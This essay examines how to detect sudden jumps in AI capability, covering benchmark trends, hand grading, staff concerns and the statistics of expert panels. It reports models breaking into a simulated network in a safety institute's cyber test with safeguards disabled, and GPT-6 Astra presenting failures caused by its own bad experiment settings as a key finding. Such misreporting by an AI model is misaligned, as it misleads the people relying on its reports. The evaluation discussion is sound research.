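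A model exactly on the faster trend, which doubles every 4.7 months, would achieve 12/4.7 = 2.55 doublings in a year. The slower trend takes more than 20 months to reach 2.55 doublings, so after one year the model would look about eight months ahead of that trend. This is more than the lead Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview, although the two measures differ. An expert who announced a jump might just be comparing a new model with an outdated trend.

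In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The people who built the test learned from its results that they had misjudged how soon a model would pass it.

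When a model goes from never completing a task to always completing it, the result can exaggerate the jump in capability. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts, and one that succeeds 98% of the time completes it in 67%. A test with several levels of difficulty shows the change more fully. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose sharply, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the hardest group.

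### Grading real work by hand

Some work can't be scored automatically, however easy or hard it is. Epoch AI has argued for regularly giving models tasks that people do in their jobs and having people judge the results, partly because benchmarks keep running into the same limitations. In a small first attempt in February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task.

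In a larger test that October, Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the output against a list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean it was fine to leave the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

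Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who had run such experiments would look at the settings first, but a reader who only checked whether the report contained an interesting finding might have given it credit.

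Hand grading can separate models that score about the same on a general index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of six newer or updated models met the employee standard on any task, but two of the Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let them do the grading.

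An index averages over many abilities, so two models with different strengths can have similar scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The record on this index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the two-point overall gap amounts to only about seven weeks of progress. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, presumably because Epoch AI had added new results.

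A model's ranking also depends on who chooses the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks, by contrast, come from one small research organisation. Both rankings may be right, but a panel that judged only one kind of work could easily mistake a gain there for a general jump in capability.

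Epoch AI also dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff have partly automated that step. Their use of the model in their own work is better evidence of its ability than a high grade. But dropping tasks once a model can do them removes its successes from the average, which makes the average a poor record of progress. A panel that wants to detect jumps should keep such tasks and report them separately.

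### Fears inside the companies

Employees of AI companies can see models that outsiders can't test. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. These sources described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

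OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

These employees have the kind of information that Go professionals lacked before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Public evidence also supports part of their claim, since an unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, the article doesn't say how many employees disagree. Their judgment that a model is too dangerous would also warn of a jump only if they made it because the model's abilities had jumped, and not because methods of controlling it had failed to keep up with steady progress.

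The sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. If so, even people with access to the models did not foresee them, although they learned of them before the public did. Staff opinions would be easier to use if each company regularly asked its employees for probabilities of specific results and kept all the answers, including those of people who saw no cause for alarm.

### What one alarm is worth

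Even a fairly reliable expert can raise mostly false alarms if jumps are rare. Suppose that one new model in 20 brings a jump. If experts match the chess players who tried to identify full-strength Stockfish, they detect 75% of the jumps and raise a false alarm for 29% of the other models. Nobody has measured the rates for AI experts who look for jumps, so these numbers serve only as an illustration. If p is the probability of a jump before the alarm, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability after one alarm:

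hp / (hp + f(1 − p)) = 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.2755) = 0.12.

Among 1,000 new models, 50 would bring a jump, and the expert would raise an alarm for about 38 of them. The expert would also raise about 276 false alarms for the other 950, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The effect of further alarms is easier to calculate using odds. The odds of a jump start at 1 to 19, and each independent alarm multiplies them by h/f, or about 2.6. Two alarms raise the probability to about 26%, three to 48% and four to 70%, assuming that nobody who looked at the model stayed silent. If one expert raises an alarm and another looks at the same model and doesn't, the probability falls back to about 4.6%, slightly below its starting value. If a newspaper quoted only the alarmed expert, its readers would get a probability about 2.6 times the correct one.

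Experts can do better without becoming more skilled if they record how confident they are. Suppose a chess player with the same ability to tell Stockfish from a human said "engine" only when very sure, so that the false alarm rate fell to 4%. The standard bell-curve model gives a hit rate of about 30%. One alarm from an expert this cautious would raise the probability of a jump to 28%, which is higher than it would be after two alarms from the original experts. But the cautious expert would miss about 70% of jumps. If experts give a probability each time, the people who use the forecasts can choose their own balance between misses and false alarms.

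### Why experts often make the same mistakes

The figure of 26% is correct only if the two experts' mistakes are independent, both when there was a jump and when there wasn't. This is seldom true of people who learned the same theory. Before 1992 nearly every backgammon expert would have recommended the slot, because they had all learned the same rule about the 5 point. They were wrong in the same positions, so asking a hundred of them would have added almost nothing to asking ten.

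Suppose that in half of cases the second expert gives the same answer as the first expert, because both apply the same rule or have read the same commentary, and that in the other half the second expert judges independently. Two alarms then raise the probability of a jump to only 16%, hardly more than one alarm does.

Adding more people doesn't fix this. If n experts give numerical ratings and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the average of their ratings is as precise as the average from

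n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With r = 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts can be worth more than two.

Security experts could have the same problem. If they all believed that an advance had to involve a new class of weakness, they would undervalue a model that chains familiar bugs into a serious attack. A panel should therefore include people who rely on different clues. In Friedel's 1980 puzzle, for example, most of the computer experts identified Belle and most of the chess experts did not. The panel should collect everyone's answers before any discussion and publish the dissenting ones. It should also measure how often members make the same mistake on samples with known answers, since people from different fields may still share assumptions from reading the same newsletters.

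### Designing an expert panel

The choice of samples matters most in an expert panel. The panel should judge the new model's work mixed with work by older models and human specialists, all on the same tasks and in the same format. Nothing should reveal who or what produced each sample. Some samples should be strange and wrong, whereas the grandmasters studied only real AlphaZero solutions.

The panel also needs enough samples to distinguish a real difference from chance. If it judges that 10 of 20 samples from the new model contain a new and good idea, compared with 5 of 20 from the old one, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. With 40 samples from each model and the same proportions, the difference is 2.4 standard errors. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 4%, a panel must judge about 75 samples that contain no advance and raise no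 alarm on any of them.

Experts should rate newness and quality separately. Somebody should then search the literature for earlier versions of each idea that scored well, because the reviewers of research proposals often failed to recognise borrowed methods. The organisers should check the quality ratings against a later result, such as an experiment, a proof check or a stronger program's analysis. They should decide which result to use before the experts see any samples, because otherwise people will be tempted to pick whichever one agrees with the panel.

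Each expert should state a probability that the model has jumped, using a definition such as "more than six months ahead of the trend on this index by 1 June". The Brier score is a simple way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the jump happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If one model in 20 brings a jump, a person who always answers 5% will average 0.0475. An expert with the error rates above, who answers 12% after an impression of a jump and 2% otherwise, will average about 0.045.

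That small improvement would be almost impossible to detect from a few major releases a year, so the organisers should also test the experts on many pairs of older models whose results are already known. The experts would see samples of each model's work without the models' names and say which model was stronger, and by how much. Kramnik did something similar with AlphaZero, but he knew the results. The test needs pairs with small differences as well as large ones, because otherwise a panel that always reports a jump would score well.

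Finally, the organisers should compare the panel's forecast with one made on the same day from the benchmark trend alone. Experts also read benchmark results, so a panel could be accurate merely by repeating them. The panel is useful only if the two forecasts combined are more accurate than the trend forecast alone.

### Expert panels or outcome tests

The main advantage of an outcome test is that people can repeat it without relying on anyone's taste. AlphaGo's ratings against other programs were public before the Lee match, and they gave reasons for caution that most professionals did not find in the Fan Hui games. Win rates also showed models' progress at the strategy game Slay the Spire, without a panel having to decide whether their moves were creative. According to Mantell and Stewart's summary, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90%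 of runs at its basic difficulty.

But outcome tests depend on experts more than their scores suggest. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index, tests whether models can take control of software through 898 known weaknesses, some of which don't allow it. The ExploitGym team privately estimated that 60% to 70% do, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. Few expert opinions get this kind of check, which is easy when the opinion is a number in a calculation.

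A benchmark can also be faulty. In October, Epoch AI verified one recent benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Even a sound benchmark stops being useful when models get close to the maximum score, and it covers only abilities that somebody thought to test.

A panel of experts helps most where no test exists yet. An expert who reads a model's work can notice that it has started to choose better questions, or that an impressive finding comes from a bad setting. Such an observation is most useful if it leads to a test that others can run. But a panel takes far more time than a test, especially when someone has to carry out each idea before the panel can judge it, as in Si and colleagues' second study.

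AISI's network test used expertise in this way. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when building its harder tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had gone through a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. The specialists knew what made a network hard to attack, but AISI was wrong about how long the test would last.
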